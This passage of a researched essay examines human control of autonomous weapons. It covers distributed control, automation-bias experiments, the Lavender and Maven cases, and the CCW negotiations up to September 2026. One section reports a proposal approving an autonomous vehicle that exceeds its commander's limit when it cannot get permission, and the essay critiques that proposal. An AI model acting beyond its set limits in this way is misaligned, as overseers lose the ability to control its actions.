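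She concludes that control is distributed among many people, and sometimes machines, who make important decisions at different times. A rule that covers only the operator and the weapon would miss most of these decisions. It might also weaken existing law if governments based it on a mistaken idea of how armed forces work. Britain takes a similar position. Jensen reports that in 2019 it told the UN experts that human control comes from the cumulative effect of many safeguards during a weapon's development and use.

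Ekelhof does not think the targeting process guarantees control. She quotes a warning in US Air Force doctrine that people absorbed in the daily routine can lose sight of their objectives, until the work becomes "blind target servicing". She also thinks autonomous technology could cause an unacceptable loss of control, though it might increase control by giving people a better picture of the battlefield. She thinks the concept of meaningful human control can still help determine what is acceptable, as long as people apply it to the whole process.

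Her evidence supports Horowitz and Scharre's point that a pilot may only be carrying out a decision that others have made. If human control required the person who releases a weapon to make the legal judgement, a great deal of ordinary bombing would not meet that standard.

### Meaningful human command

A more recent proposal would replace control with command. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue that armed forces should treat autonomous machines somewhat like trusted junior officers. They base this on mission command, a tradition with roots in the Prussian army, in which a commander states what she wants to achieve, why, and how much risk she accepts, and lets her subordinates work out how. The philosopher Kate Devitt introduced the term in 2023 for a different scheme, in which people would set out in advance what a machine may do in various situations,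 much as patients leave instructions about their medical care.

Hepworth and colleagues have three main complaints about control. Constant supervision needs a radio link that an enemy can jam. Waiting for a human decision loses the speed that makes autonomy useful. And it seems paradoxical to buy autonomous machines and then prevent them from acting autonomously. They want the commander to keep authority and responsibility for the mission while the machine decides how to carry it out within limits she has set. They would hold the military unit as a whole accountable through its existing rules and habits of command.

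Their fictional example is a driverless vehicle that takes a wounded soldier to hospital. It offers the commander three routes, and she chooses the one that balances speed against concealment. She tells it to report any detour that would lengthen the journey by more than 5 per cent. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle asks for permission, but its message does not get through, and it takes the detour anyway. The commander approves once she hears about it.

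This is a sensible way to run an ambulance but a worrying model for a weapon, because the vehicle exceeds a limit just when nobody can tell it not to. Hepworth and colleagues approve of this as the sort of initiative they would expect from a good soldier. A munition with the same freedom might lose its radio link, find no enemy vehicles in its 4 square kilometres, and infer that its commander would want it to search the next valley. Under the US directive, a weapon that cannot finish within the intended time and area should stop or seek further input, which is much safer.

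The proposal also rejects a kind of control that is stricter than many advocates of meaningful human control want. Hepworth and colleagues define meaningful human control as direct oversight with the ability to intervene. Roff and Moyes require less, since they allow an automatic cut-off. If a commander's intent included limits on area, time and targets that the machine could not override, command would be hard to distinguish from control.

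The remaining difference is troubling. Hepworth and colleagues say their approach does not try to predict what the machine will do, which may be impossible in some situations. They would instead shape its decisions with constraints that reflect the commander's own legal and ethical constraints. They also suggest giving robots the equivalent of a rank to symbolize what each is suited to do, although they warn against thinking of machines as people. But a commander who cannot predict what a weapon will attack has not judged the attack, whatever the weapon's rank.

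### Who knows the facts when the weapon strikes

Ekelhof's pilot can drop a bomb without making a legal judgement because other people have examined that particular compound, and it stays at the coordinates they approved. If a weapon instead searches for troop carriers, analysts can approve troop carriers as a type of target, lawyers can approve the weapon, and a commander can approve the area, but none of them has looked at the vehicle it eventually hits. Their separate approvals may therefore not add up to a judgement about that vehicle, even though the same division of work does produce a judgement about a fixed target.

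Delays between these steps make this worse. Suppose that analysts confirm on Monday that only military vehicles use a road, and a lawyer relies on their finding to approve the plan on Tuesday. On Wednesday a nearby bridge collapses and civilian traffic moves to the road, but the analysts are now working on other targets. On Thursday an operator launches the weapon, relying on both the analysts and the lawyer. Each of them behaved reasonably, but no one was responsible for noticing that the bridge had collapsed.

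The law partly addresses this problem. According to IIHL, the duty to take precautions falls on those with the authority and practical ability to take them. Jensen cites the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an experts' guide to the law on cyber operations, for the view that people who did not plan an attack must also act if they learn that its target is protected. But in a process with many participants, the person who learns of the bridge may have no authority over the weapon, and the information may never reach the person who does. The duty to act on such information does little good unless someone is assigned to look for it.

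Defenders of distributed control can answer, correctly, that the pilot above the clouds knew nothing new either, but somebody could have radioed the pilot until the bomb was released. These defenders also tend to assume that a person is paying attention to current conditions. Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, concludes that weapons that perform targeting tasks without direct human input would be lawful in many situations if states followed steps like NATO's. One of his conditions is that people decide when and how to use the weapon based on the circumstances at the time, which comes close to what Roff and Moyes want from a tactical commander.

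Roff and Moyes do not deny that control is distributed, but they want it at the tactical level as well as at the others. The disagreement is about whether earlier decisions can replace a judgement close to the attack. They mostly can for a fixed target that people have recently examined, but not for a class of targets over a long period, because the facts that make a strike lawful do not yet exist when people make those decisions.

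Another guest post on the same blog, ICRC (2018), argues more pessimistically that putting a person near the attack will not help, because the technology itself gradually removes the room for human moral judgement. People have trouble thinking clearly through a machine's interface, cannot know enough about the mass of data an AI system uses, and run out of time once the machine identifies targets for itself.

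The illustrative figures partly support this worry. An army could divide the eight-hour rural search into 16 half-hour attacks and require a new human order before each. Each attack would involve about 25 encounters and 0.25 wrongful strikes, so there would still be four wrongful strikes in total. The extra orders would save lives only if the person giving them had learned something since the last one and was willing to move or stop the search.

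## Whether a human who approves a strike exercises judgement

Someone who gives a separate order for each strike may still be acting on a machine's advice, because decision-support software proposes targets for a person to accept or reject. Roff and Moyes's premise that pressing a button without understanding is not control seems to apply here, but it needs some refinement.

An officer who approves targets proposed by software can exercise judgement without understanding how the software works. A doctor does the same when she prescribes a drug on the basis of a blood test. She may not know how the laboratory's machine works, but she would question a result that made no sense for her patient. The officer likewise needs some means of noticing that the software is wrong, enough time to do so, and the authority to say no. If he lacks these, he will approve whatever the software proposes, and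 his approval will involve no judgement.

When the machine is right, careful and careless reviewers both approve its proposals, so an army can't tell from a high approval rate whether its reviewers are careful. Because the two groups behave differently only when the machine is wrong, the most useful evidence comes from experiments in which researchers deliberately give people bad advice.

### Why people accept a machine's mistakes

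Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) distinguish errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm, from errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation.

People also make the opposite mistake of rejecting a machine's advice when they have good reason to trust it, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the Iranian airliner that the USS Vincennes shot down. By their account, the ship's combat system correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own mistaken judgement instead. Letting a person overrule a machine may therefore cause deaths as well as prevent them.

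Haste is one of several conditions that make automation bias worse. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* imagines a fighter pilot who supervises a drone during a battle. The drone's software quickly produces a list of targets, and in the rush the pilot fails to notice that it has wrongly tagged a civilian aircraft as a threat. This is only a thought experiment, but a heavy workload would rush a reviewer in the same way. A reviewer who has to check 40 targets in an eight-hour shift has 12 minutes for each, but only 72 seconds if there are 400.

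Opaque output can also keep a reviewer from exercising judgement. The errors of current AI systems often look plausible, as Kahn and colleagues point out, so the reviewer can't tell a bad recommendation from a good one by looking at the screen. If she can't see what evidence the software used, she has little to question.

A good record can also make people careless. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more of these errors when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 targets, of which 50 are wrong, and reviewers catch 90 per cent of the mistakes, so five get through. An improved version makes only 20 mistakes, but the reviewers have come to trust it and catch only half of them, so ten get through. Real reviewers might not relax that much. But an army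 that measured only the software's accuracy would think its strikes had become safer, even if more wrong targets were being approved.

*Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* reports an experiment in which people tried to detect undersea threats with software that marks possible targets. The software did not improve their performance at times of day when they were alert. When they were tired, they still detected targets about as well with its help, but became more confident in their false alarms. This is a concern for any safeguard that depends on people noticing their own doubts.

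### Friend or foe in ten seconds

Horowitz, who co-wrote the 2015 primer on human control, later worked with Kahn to test how people use advice from machines (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2023). About 9,000 adults in nine countries each looked at ten pictures of aircraft and decided whether each aircraft was friendly or hostile, using features such as the shape of the wings and tail. They had seven or ten seconds for each picture, and part of the aircraft was hidden. In most rounds an adviser then offered an opinion, and the person could change their answer. The adviser was either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and either well tested or still in testing. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied the type of adviser, its testing status and whether its advice was right.

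People who knew least about AI changed their answers after its advice about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with a moderate background in AI and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that people with a moderate background know enough to believe they understand the technology, but not enough to recognise its limits. When the adviser was well tested, people were most willing to change their answers for a human, but when the software was still in testing and the human only half-trained, they were more willing to do so for the AI.

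These percentages measure how often people changed their minds, sometimes correctly. The curve therefore shows how much people rely on AI, and only indirectly how often they rely on it wrongly. The participants were also members of the public, whose mistakes harmed nobody.

Kahn and colleagues dealt with some of these problems by repeating the experiment in May 2025 with 236 US Army cadets at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They also analysed right and wrong advice separately, using only the easier rounds, in which people could check the aircraft against a guide. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the civilians in 9.0 per cent. In a statistical model that used only rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, skill and background in AI, the rates were 8.3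 and 18.2 per cent.

This is encouraging, but the two groups differed in many ways besides military training. In the practice rounds, the cadets identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly. The civilians identified only 52 per cent, which is hardly better than guessing, so they had good reason to take advice. Skill doesn't seem to explain the whole difference between the groups, since the difference remained after adjusting for practice scores. But the civilians also took part in 2022, before many people had used AI chatbots, and came from nine countries. Kahn and colleagues defend the comparison but acknowledge they can't prove that training made the cadets more careful.

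They also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials, almost the same as the civilians' 45.1 per cent. This figure is hard to interpret because the AI was right in only about half of the rounds, which would mean that cadets rejected nearly nine out of ten correct recommendations. It probably includes rounds in which a cadet had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

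Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still being tested. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Trusting a tested adviser more would be a good habit in an army with reliable test results, but in the experiment the "extensively tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other. A reviewer with the same habit could be badly misled by a weapon or targeting system that engineers had tested thoroughly in the wrong conditions.

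### When people cannot check

An experiment with civilians produced much worse results. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked people to play a drone operator. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight pictures of places for about two-thirds of a second each, with a symbol marking each place as containing enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot then gave a randomly generated opinion, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

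In the first experiment, 135 participants reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of the cases where the robot disagreed with them. In the second, 423 online participants did so in 67.3 per cent. Accuracy in the second experiment fell from 65.0 per cent to 41.3 per cent when the robot disagreed, which is below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The robot's introduction included a warning that it could make mistakes. Participants were somewhat less willing to change their minds if they had first identified the target as civilian, which suggests that they took the task seriously.

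Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task does not resemble real military procedures, so the 67 per cent figure is not an estimate of what happens in a targeting cell. Participants who changed their answers had been only about half confident in them at first, and they had no feedback on their own or the robot's accuracy. It was sensible to consider a second opinion in that situation, although the robot's advice was useless. But a real reviewer may also have to decide on uncertain evidence, without finding out later whether she was right.

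The two experiments used different measures, so their percentages are not directly comparable. The results probably differ partly because the cadets could check the advice against a picture and a guide, whereas Holbrook's participants had only their memory of a symbol. In both experiments, people made up their own minds before seeing the machine's answer. A reviewer working through a list of targets often starts with that answer, which may make it harder for her to form an independent view, so the experiments could understate the problem for her. They also did not measure errors of omission, which Kahn and colleagues say their design could not do.

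In *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues studied moral advice over a longer period. Sixty-two American military cadets worked for three months in a simulated command centre, 41 with a robot adviser and the rest with a human one. The cadets then had to weigh soldiers' lives against civilians' lives in an imaginary war. Sacrificing all the soldiers would lead to about 6 million deaths in total, and sacrificing all the civilians to about 4 million. Three other options were compromises between these two.

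After each cadet had chosen, the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians. Thirty of the 62 moved in that direction. The adviser then recommended the opposite, and 28 of those 30 changed their answers again. Some cadets wrote that they did not trust a computer's morals, but almost exactly the same proportion of cadets changed their answers with the robot adviser as with the human one.

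Choosing between millions of deaths is very different from approving a target. The dilemma also has no agreed answer, so a cadet who changed her mind had not necessarily made a mistake. Still, the result complicates the idea that automation is the problem. If people defer to a trusted colleague as readily as to a robot, replacing the software with a human analyst would not by itself make the reviewer more independent. However, a machine can give the same bad advice to every reviewer in an army at once.

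### The Patriot accidents

In two accidents in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft and killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn describe the accidents as a complicated series of failures by people and machines. The causes included an error by an automated aid and problems with the tracking and identification systems, which should have distinguished friendly aircraft from enemy missiles. The army's established practice was to favour the system's automatic settings.

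A battery's default setting changes what its crew has to do. If it normally fires automatically, a crew member needs a reason to intervene and may have very little time to find one, whereas if it fires only on her order, she needs a reason to shoot. The same people, with the same training and the same screens, can therefore exercise quite different amounts of judgement depending on the default.

The accidents also suggest that automation bias is not purely a weakness of individuals. Superiors and engineers had chosen the default and designed the identification system, which made it likely that the person at the console would go along with the machine. But the same facts can be used to defend automatic air defence, because a crew that waits for certainty may let a real missile through. The accidents are therefore better evidence about how to set up such a system than about whether to have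 one.

### Lavender and the war in Gaza

The Israeli military used Lavender in Gaza to search large databases of suspected combatants and recommend targets. Lavender is a decision-support system rather than an autonomous weapon, because a person has to decide whether to act on its recommendations.

Accounts differ on what that person contributed. Early reports claimed reviewers had only seconds to decide on a strike. Kahn and colleagues think this was probably incorrect. Citing a *Washington Post* investigation from December 2024, they argue that Israel's use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence its commanders were willing to accept under its rules of engagement.

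If the early reports were right, the reviewer closely resembled the person in Roff and Moyes's premise. A few seconds might be enough to notice an obvious error, such as a name that appears twice, but would not be enough to examine why the software had linked a man to an armed group or to find out who else was in the building.

On the second account, people did exercise judgement, but much of it came earlier, when a commander decided what level of confidence to require from the system. That decision is serious, because it determines roughly how many mistakes the army will accept. But it covers a whole category of people, and the commander who makes it knows that some of those on the list will be civilians without knowing which ones. Somebody still has to look at each person and at the surroundings of each strike if the army is going to spare any of them.

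The two accounts are also compatible. A commander could set a strict confidence threshold and still leave reviewers too little time, or set a loose one and give them an hour for each case. The length of the review is a poor measure of judgement, since a reviewer can spend an hour reading evidence that all comes from the same software. How often reviewers rejected a recommendation, and how often they turned out to be right, would be more informative. Whether anyone would be liable for a mistake they approved is a separate question.

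### Iran, 2026

American forces used AI to speed up their targeting during the 2026 war against Iran. Kahn and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report from March that US Central Command extensively used the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources and uses computer vision to help identify targets. The system reportedly gave senior commanders information in minutes instead of hours or days, and helped the United States attack thousands of targets in a short time.

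According to Kahn and colleagues, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with only 20 people. The older cell had needed more than 2,000 support staff. Software presumably replaced a great deal of copying, searching and waiting, which is no loss. But some of those 2,000 people would also have looked at the evidence, and with a staff of 20, far fewer people can notice that something is wrong and raise a doubt.

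Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) note in *Beyond Killer Robots* that reports of civilian casualties in Iran increased concern about the use of algorithms in targeting. Those reports do not establish that the software proposed the wrong targets or that reviewers missed its errors, since people also selected wrong targets long before they had AI. But an army that saves hours on each target can use them either to examine each target more carefully or to attack more targets, and the reported pace in Iran suggests that attacking more had a strong appeal.

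### What might help

By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed a US-led declaration on military AI that asks states to train the people who use or approve these systems, partly to reduce automation bias. The West Point experiment is the best evidence that training might work, but it compared cadets with civilians rather than trained cadets with untrained ones. If Horowitz and Kahn are right that people rely on AI most when they know a little about it, a short course might even make wary beginners overconfident.

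These experiments provide little direct evidence that slowing down would improve reviewers' decisions. People in the nine-country study changed their answers somewhat more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds also hid more of the aircraft, so the result does not show the effect of a few extra seconds. Extra time helps only if the reviewer has something to examine. Delay can also endanger a ship under missile attack. That danger is a much weaker argument against taking more time over a list of buildings or suspects, because the army itself usually sets the pace.

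An explanation from the software may help an expert find the weak point in a recommendation, but it can give a novice false reassurance. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports how people in an experiment responded when their first answer differed from the AI's suggestion. Given a written explanation, participants with no experience of AI switched to the AI's answer in 76.7 per cent of cases when it was right and 73.3 per cent when it was wrong. Those with experience were better at telling good advice from bad, switching in 51.1 and 36.9 per cent of cases respectively, though they also rejected more good advice.

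Some people would require reviewers to write down their reasons, which would at least leave investigators a record. But in the study by Tossell and colleagues, every cadet had to explain each answer they gave after receiving advice, and nearly half still moved towards the first recommendation. Very few wrote that they were just following the adviser. They usually gave moral reasons of their own, such as reducing the number of deaths or protecting the innocent. These explanations may have been sincere, but an investigator who read them could easily miss how much the advice had mattered. Because every cadet had to give reasons, the study cannot show whether people who didn't have to would have been swayed more. The record might be more useful if reviewers had to say what evidence they had looked at apart from the machine's output.

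Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they receive advice, or giving advice only when they ask. They cite an experiment in which similar measures reduced excessive trust in AI, but the task was planning healthy meals. Their own participants had already committed to an answer before the robot spoke, and most still deferred to it. Deciding first is probably not enough if people have no independent way to check the answer.

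Independent checking is the most promising option. Kahn and colleagues report that the most effective designs get users to think critically about the output and verify it themselves, which is consistent with the difference between their cadets and Holbrook's participants. A reviewer could check a suspected troop carrier by looking at new images from another sensor. Checking is much harder when the software has flagged a person based on a faint pattern in thousands of phone records, because the reviewer may have no other source that could show the pattern is misleading.

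Armies could also use the researchers' method in exercises, inserting known errors among the machine's recommendations and counting how many the reviewers catch at the pace and staffing they would have in war. If a unit's reviewers caught almost none, their approval would involve very little human judgement, even with a person in the loop.

### Stricter limits or better design

Supporters and opponents of a treaty can both use these findings. Supporters can say that even cadets safely at a screen, with the answer in a guide, sometimes followed wrong advice. They can argue that if approval is this unreliable, governments should limit what the weapons may attack, and where, instead of counting on a tired officer to catch mistakes. They might also want the rules to cover decision-support systems, because if a reviewer approves everything, the software in effect chooses the targets.

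An opponent can reply that the cadets made less than half as many of these errors as the civilians, and that armies can improve training, staffing and screens without a new treaty. Kahn and colleagues add that senior people are at fault if they write operating procedures that instruct soldiers to trust an algorithm more than it deserves. A new rule about recommendations would also not cover systems that only display a picture of the battlefield, which Hepworth and colleagues point out still influence what a commander decides.

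The case for better design is strong where people can check the machine's output and an army can show that they do. Limits on the weapon's use offer more protection when the evidence is too obscure, or the time too short, for people to check. A government that presents human approval as a safeguard is asking others to rely on its reviewers, so it seems fair to expect it to show that they catch mistakes.

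### What the public accepts

Roff and Moyes's other premise, that people broadly find force without human control unacceptable, is a claim about public opinion. Jungherr and colleagues collected relevant evidence in January 2026, when the polling company Ipsos asked 9,000 people in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States to rate six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate).

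In every country, people were more comfortable with non-lethal uses, such as planning evacuation routes, than with uses that involved killing. Among the lethal uses, they preferred software that identifies targets for future air strikes to software that suggests attacks during combat. In every country, they gave the lowest rating to a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention. The difference in comfort between lethal and non-lethal uses was smaller in China and Taiwan than in Europe.

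This supports the premise only in part. People liked fully autonomous killing least, but its average rating fell below the midpoint of 4 only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89. Elsewhere, people typically accepted it without enthusiasm. The question described a defensive system, and people might have been less tolerant of one that searches for targets. The survey also left out Ukraine, Russia and Israel, where military AI is much less hypothetical.

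People who objected morally to machines making life-and-death decisions were clearly more hostile to the fully autonomous system, but their objections had almost no connection with their views of military AI in general. The best predictor of support was a belief that AI benefits society. Surprisingly, people who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of them may see it as a dangerous technology that their own country needs.

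The respondents valued having a person involved in decisions to kill, but the questions left out how long that person would have to decide, what she could see, and how often she refused. A government therefore could not fairly cite these answers as public support for a system in which an officer approves hundreds of targets a day and almost never rejects one.

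## How the UN talks have worded human control, and what they decided

Governments have discussed human control under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) since 2014. The parties decide by consensus, so the texts they adopt contain only what all of them, including Russia, the United States and Austria, can accept. Many speakers used the phrase "meaningful human control" at the first meeting, but later drafts use other words.

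### From informal meetings to eleven principles

In 2013 the parties asked experts only "to discuss the questions" that autonomous weapons raise, according to Digital Watch's chronology of the talks, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The informal meetings that followed in 2014, 2015 and 2016 could not take decisions, so speakers could try out ideas without committing their governments. In December 2016 the convention's Fifth Review Conference created the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which first met in November 2017. Its members are governments rather than individual experts, and they mostly send diplomats, military officers and lawyers.

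The GGE agreed on ten guiding principles in 2018 and an eleventh in 2019. Under one of them, people remain responsible for decisions to use weapons throughout a weapon's life cycle, because accountability cannot be transferred to machines. Another is that policymakers should not anthropomorphise the technology. Roff and Moyes had argued for much the same in 2016, so the governments had largely come to share their view on whether such weapons are tools or agents. The governments could agree to this easily because none of them had proposed holding a weapon itself legally responsible, and because a state can insist that people remain responsible while making it very hard to identify them.

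Under the principle added in 2019, "human-machine interaction" should ensure that any use of the weapons complies with international law. This interaction may take various forms and happen at various stages of a weapon's life. An engineer who sets a target profile years before a war interacts with the weapon, and so does an officer who approves a strike. The phrase didn't commit anyone to requiring an officer's approval, which is probably why everyone could accept it.

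### A refused mandate and a new one

Supporters of a treaty hoped that the Sixth Review Conference, in December 2021, would open negotiations. The German magazine Stern reported in *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* that Russia, the United States and others resisted. The conference sent the matter back to the expert group, which was given ten days of meetings in 2022, according to GGE on LAWS (2022). The parties also reaffirmed the 2019 principles. The American delegation said that a non-binding text would do a lot to clarify what international law requires. Switzerland, also speaking for Germany, complained that some countries had abused the consensus rule.

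The UN experts did make progress on substance. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023) describes the report they adopted that May, under which states must comply with international law throughout a weapon's life cycle. The report's measures include limits on the types of target and on how long and how widely a weapon may operate. The ICRC wanted the same kinds of limits in a treaty, so by 2023 the parties disagreed more about whether to make the limits binding than about which limits matter.

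Later that year the parties gave the GGE a new mandate for 2024 to 2026, to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". According to SIPRI, the last phrase left open whether the instrument would be legally binding. This allowed opponents of a treaty to help draft the elements, even though the result might become a treaty.

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, circulated a first draft in 2024 and kept revising it, so delegates called it the rolling text. According to a machine-generated United Nations transcript, he later said the draft had helped delegations move from political positions to legal, military and technical questions. They spent 30 days on it in formal meetings and many more in informal ones.

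### Why "meaningful" lost out

The rolling text used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The word "meaningful" disappeared despite having powerful supporters. China, for example, has consistently told the GGE that autonomous weapons must stay under meaningful human control to meet the standards of humanitarian law, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics*. But the GGE decides by consensus, so supporters cannot outvote opponents.

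The new phrase looks like a compromise between the American policy of "appropriate" human judgement and the campaigners' demand for control. Israel, Russia and the United States still objected to it in 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. Russia said the term was subjective and had no general relation to international law. The United States said it was new and that humanitarian law did not require it. It added that states already understood "meaningful human control" and similar terms differently, and that combining judgement and control in one standard would allow even more interpretations.

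The American complaint about different readings is fair, but it applies equally to "appropriate levels of human judgment", which the Defense Department has never defined. The objection to joining "judgment" and "control" seems more important, because a government may be willing to promise that a person will judge whether to launch a weapon but not that anyone will control it afterwards.

Dropping "meaningful" removed the implication that a person can be present, and even press the button, without exercising control. "Context-appropriate" implies only that the right amount of control varies. On Roff and Moyes's view the loss need not matter much, because they had said that "meaningful" merely showed that governments still had to work out what control requires.

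By the final session, even the term "human control" was in doubt. UNODA listed a side event held by outside groups with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title.

### The text of December 2025

As of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS had provisional consensus on a rolling text, with nothing agreed until everything was agreed. The text would prohibit weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, that cause unnecessary suffering or that nobody can use lawfully. It would also prohibit attacking civilians, and using a weapon if its effects in an attack cannot be anticipated and limited as humanitarian law requires.

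These prohibitions add little to existing law. A provision on supply, which had more practical detail, would require states to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully. States could keep the minimum needed for training and developing countermeasures, but would have to destroy them afterwards.

The requirement of human judgement and control came with five measures that states "should" take:

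- A person in a responsible chain of command assesses the legal obligations, with due regard for ethical considerations.
- The people responsible can adequately anticipate and control the weapon's effects, including through limits on types of target, duration, area and the number of engagements.
- The weapon cannot significantly change the parameters of its mission without human intervention, including through machine learning during the operation.
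- People can deactivate the weapon in time, or it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.
- The weapon stays within a defined perimeter and is used only against military objects.

The draft also called for states to test the weapons under realistic conditions, train their operators and reduce automation bias. In effect, it turned much of Roff and Moyes's account into instructions, but it left out their word "meaningful" and mostly used "should" instead of "must". The Harpy's nine-hour patrol over an inhabited region would have been hard to defend under these measures, although the draft set no maximum duration or area.

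The ICRC understood the last measure, on military objects, as restricting the weapons to objectives that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. The wording was looser than that, because a bus that carries troops for a week might also count as a military object. The draft report of July 2026 no longer included the restriction.

In another respect, the July draft was stronger than the December text. According to the ICRC, it required a weapon's functioning to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, four words that do not appear in the December text. The July draft also kept the ban on using weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit. The ICRC urged governments not to weaken the draft.

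### "Control and human judgment"

The group met for the last time from 31 August to 4 September 2026. That week the chair proposed reversing the key phrase to "control and human judgment". The machine-made transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) shows that delegates regarded the change as substantive.

Israel said that the phrase "human judgement and control", in which "human" naturally applies to both nouns, strongly invited people to read it as requiring ongoing human control while a weapon operates. It preferred the new order because people may also exercise judgement through a weapon's design, its settings, the planning of the mission or the decision to activate it. Britain agreed with the change, saying that judgement must remain human but that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls needed to comply with the law. Portugal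 had argued that control must be inherently human too. Greece and Canada preferred the old wording but were willing to give it up. Greece was willing because other words in the paragraph made clear that humans exercise the control.

If an officer sets a one-hour timer on a munition, the timer controls the munition by limiting it, and the officer has exercised judgement by setting it. On the British reading that could be enough, if the officer judged well. Roff and Moyes cannot easily object, since their briefing allows "another system" to intervene. But the new order makes it easier for a government to count the software's limits as the control and the officer's decision at launch as the judgement, even if nobody monitors the weapon after that.

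Delegates also argued about what happens after launch. One proposal would have required people to remain able to put their judgement into effect throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore replied that this was impossible in air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds. Bangladesh, by contrast, was concerned that human involvement could become remote or procedural, because the draft allowed people to exercise control "directly or indirectly".

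The ICRC took a position between these. It told the meeting that humanitarian law requires people to control a weapon's effects "in the circumstances of a specific attack", but not necessarily to control the weapon itself directly. Like New Zealand, the ICRC also said that a person should act on her judgement as well as make it. Requiring control over effects is a good answer to Singapore, because a ship's crew can control the effects of an air-defence gun by limiting where and when it fires, even if nobody can react to each missile. It is less reassuring for a weapon that searches for hours, because the circumstances of the attack may change during the search.

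Participants also disagreed about whether the measures were obligations or suggestions. Bangladesh complained that expressions such as "can limit" and "inter alia" risked making safeguards optional. Egypt and the ICRC wanted every measure to apply to every autonomous weapon, though the details could vary. Canada answered that the measures should depend on context and were not existing or cumulative obligations.

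### The last two days

On the morning of 3 September the chair circulated a revised draft, and a second United Nations transcript records his explanation of the changes. He had deleted the paragraph on making, acquiring and transferring unlawful weapons because he could not find a suitable verb. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, and "should" might have suggested that states' existing duties were optional. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the deletion, but none of them rejected the draft over it.

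Another change that day was to a passage in the draft that asked states to ensure that people understood the weapons' capabilities and effects. The chair said that understanding is difficult to ensure, so the new version asked states to ensure that the capabilities and effects *can* be understood.

Many delegations were ready to accept the result. South Korea said the group had reached its destination. Switzerland called the draft a "possible landing zone" and warned that further deletions could jeopardize the whole package. The United States said it mainly wanted to ensure the text stated the law accurately.

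Further deletions followed anyway. The draft of 3 September still contained the requirements of predictability and explainability. Some delegations had objected that these were not agreed legal terms, and another United Nations transcript records a delegation suggesting that a qualifier such as "adequately" might solve the problem. The final report omitted both terms. At the following week's preparatory meeting for the Review Conference, Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed changes, some of them fundamental, at the last minute.

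On the Friday evening, the chair proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic custom that lets a meeting run past midnight without officially overrunning. The group therefore dates the adoption of its report to 4 September, although Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September.

### What the experts adopted

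The table shows how the main provisions changed. The entries for the July draft rely on the ICRC's description, and the entries for the adopted report rely on accounts by the chair, Austria and Human Rights Watch.

| Provision | December 2025 | July 2026 | Adopted in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard of control | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Human judgement and control | Control and human judgement |
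| Weapons that cannot be used lawfully | Use prohibited | Use prohibited | Restrictions kept |
| Making and transferring such weapons | States "shall refrain" | Included among the prohibitions | Deleted |
| Predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable functioning | Not required in those words | Required | Deleted |
| Use only against military objects | Included | Deleted | No reported return |

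"Context-appropriate" seems to have been dropped from the standard, although context remained part of the debate because the chair had moved it to a separate paragraph during the week. In the United Nations transcript of the preparatory meeting, the chair presents "a requirement of controlling human judgment". This is presumably an automatic transcription error for "control and human judgment", the phrase he uses a few words later. Türkiye also referred to "control and human judgment" throughout the text when it recorded its reservations on the final evening. For the United States, Israel and Russia, the important gain was probably the separation of judgement from control.

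According to Human Rights Watch, the final report also no longer refers to the design and development of the weapons or to ethical considerations. The group adds that the report covers only humanitarian law, whereas earlier drafts covered all international law. The scope may be slightly wider, since the chair spoke in his summary of "international law applicable in armed conflict", a phrase in line with the convention's preamble. Under either reading, the report does not cover police who use such a weapon against a crowd in peacetime.

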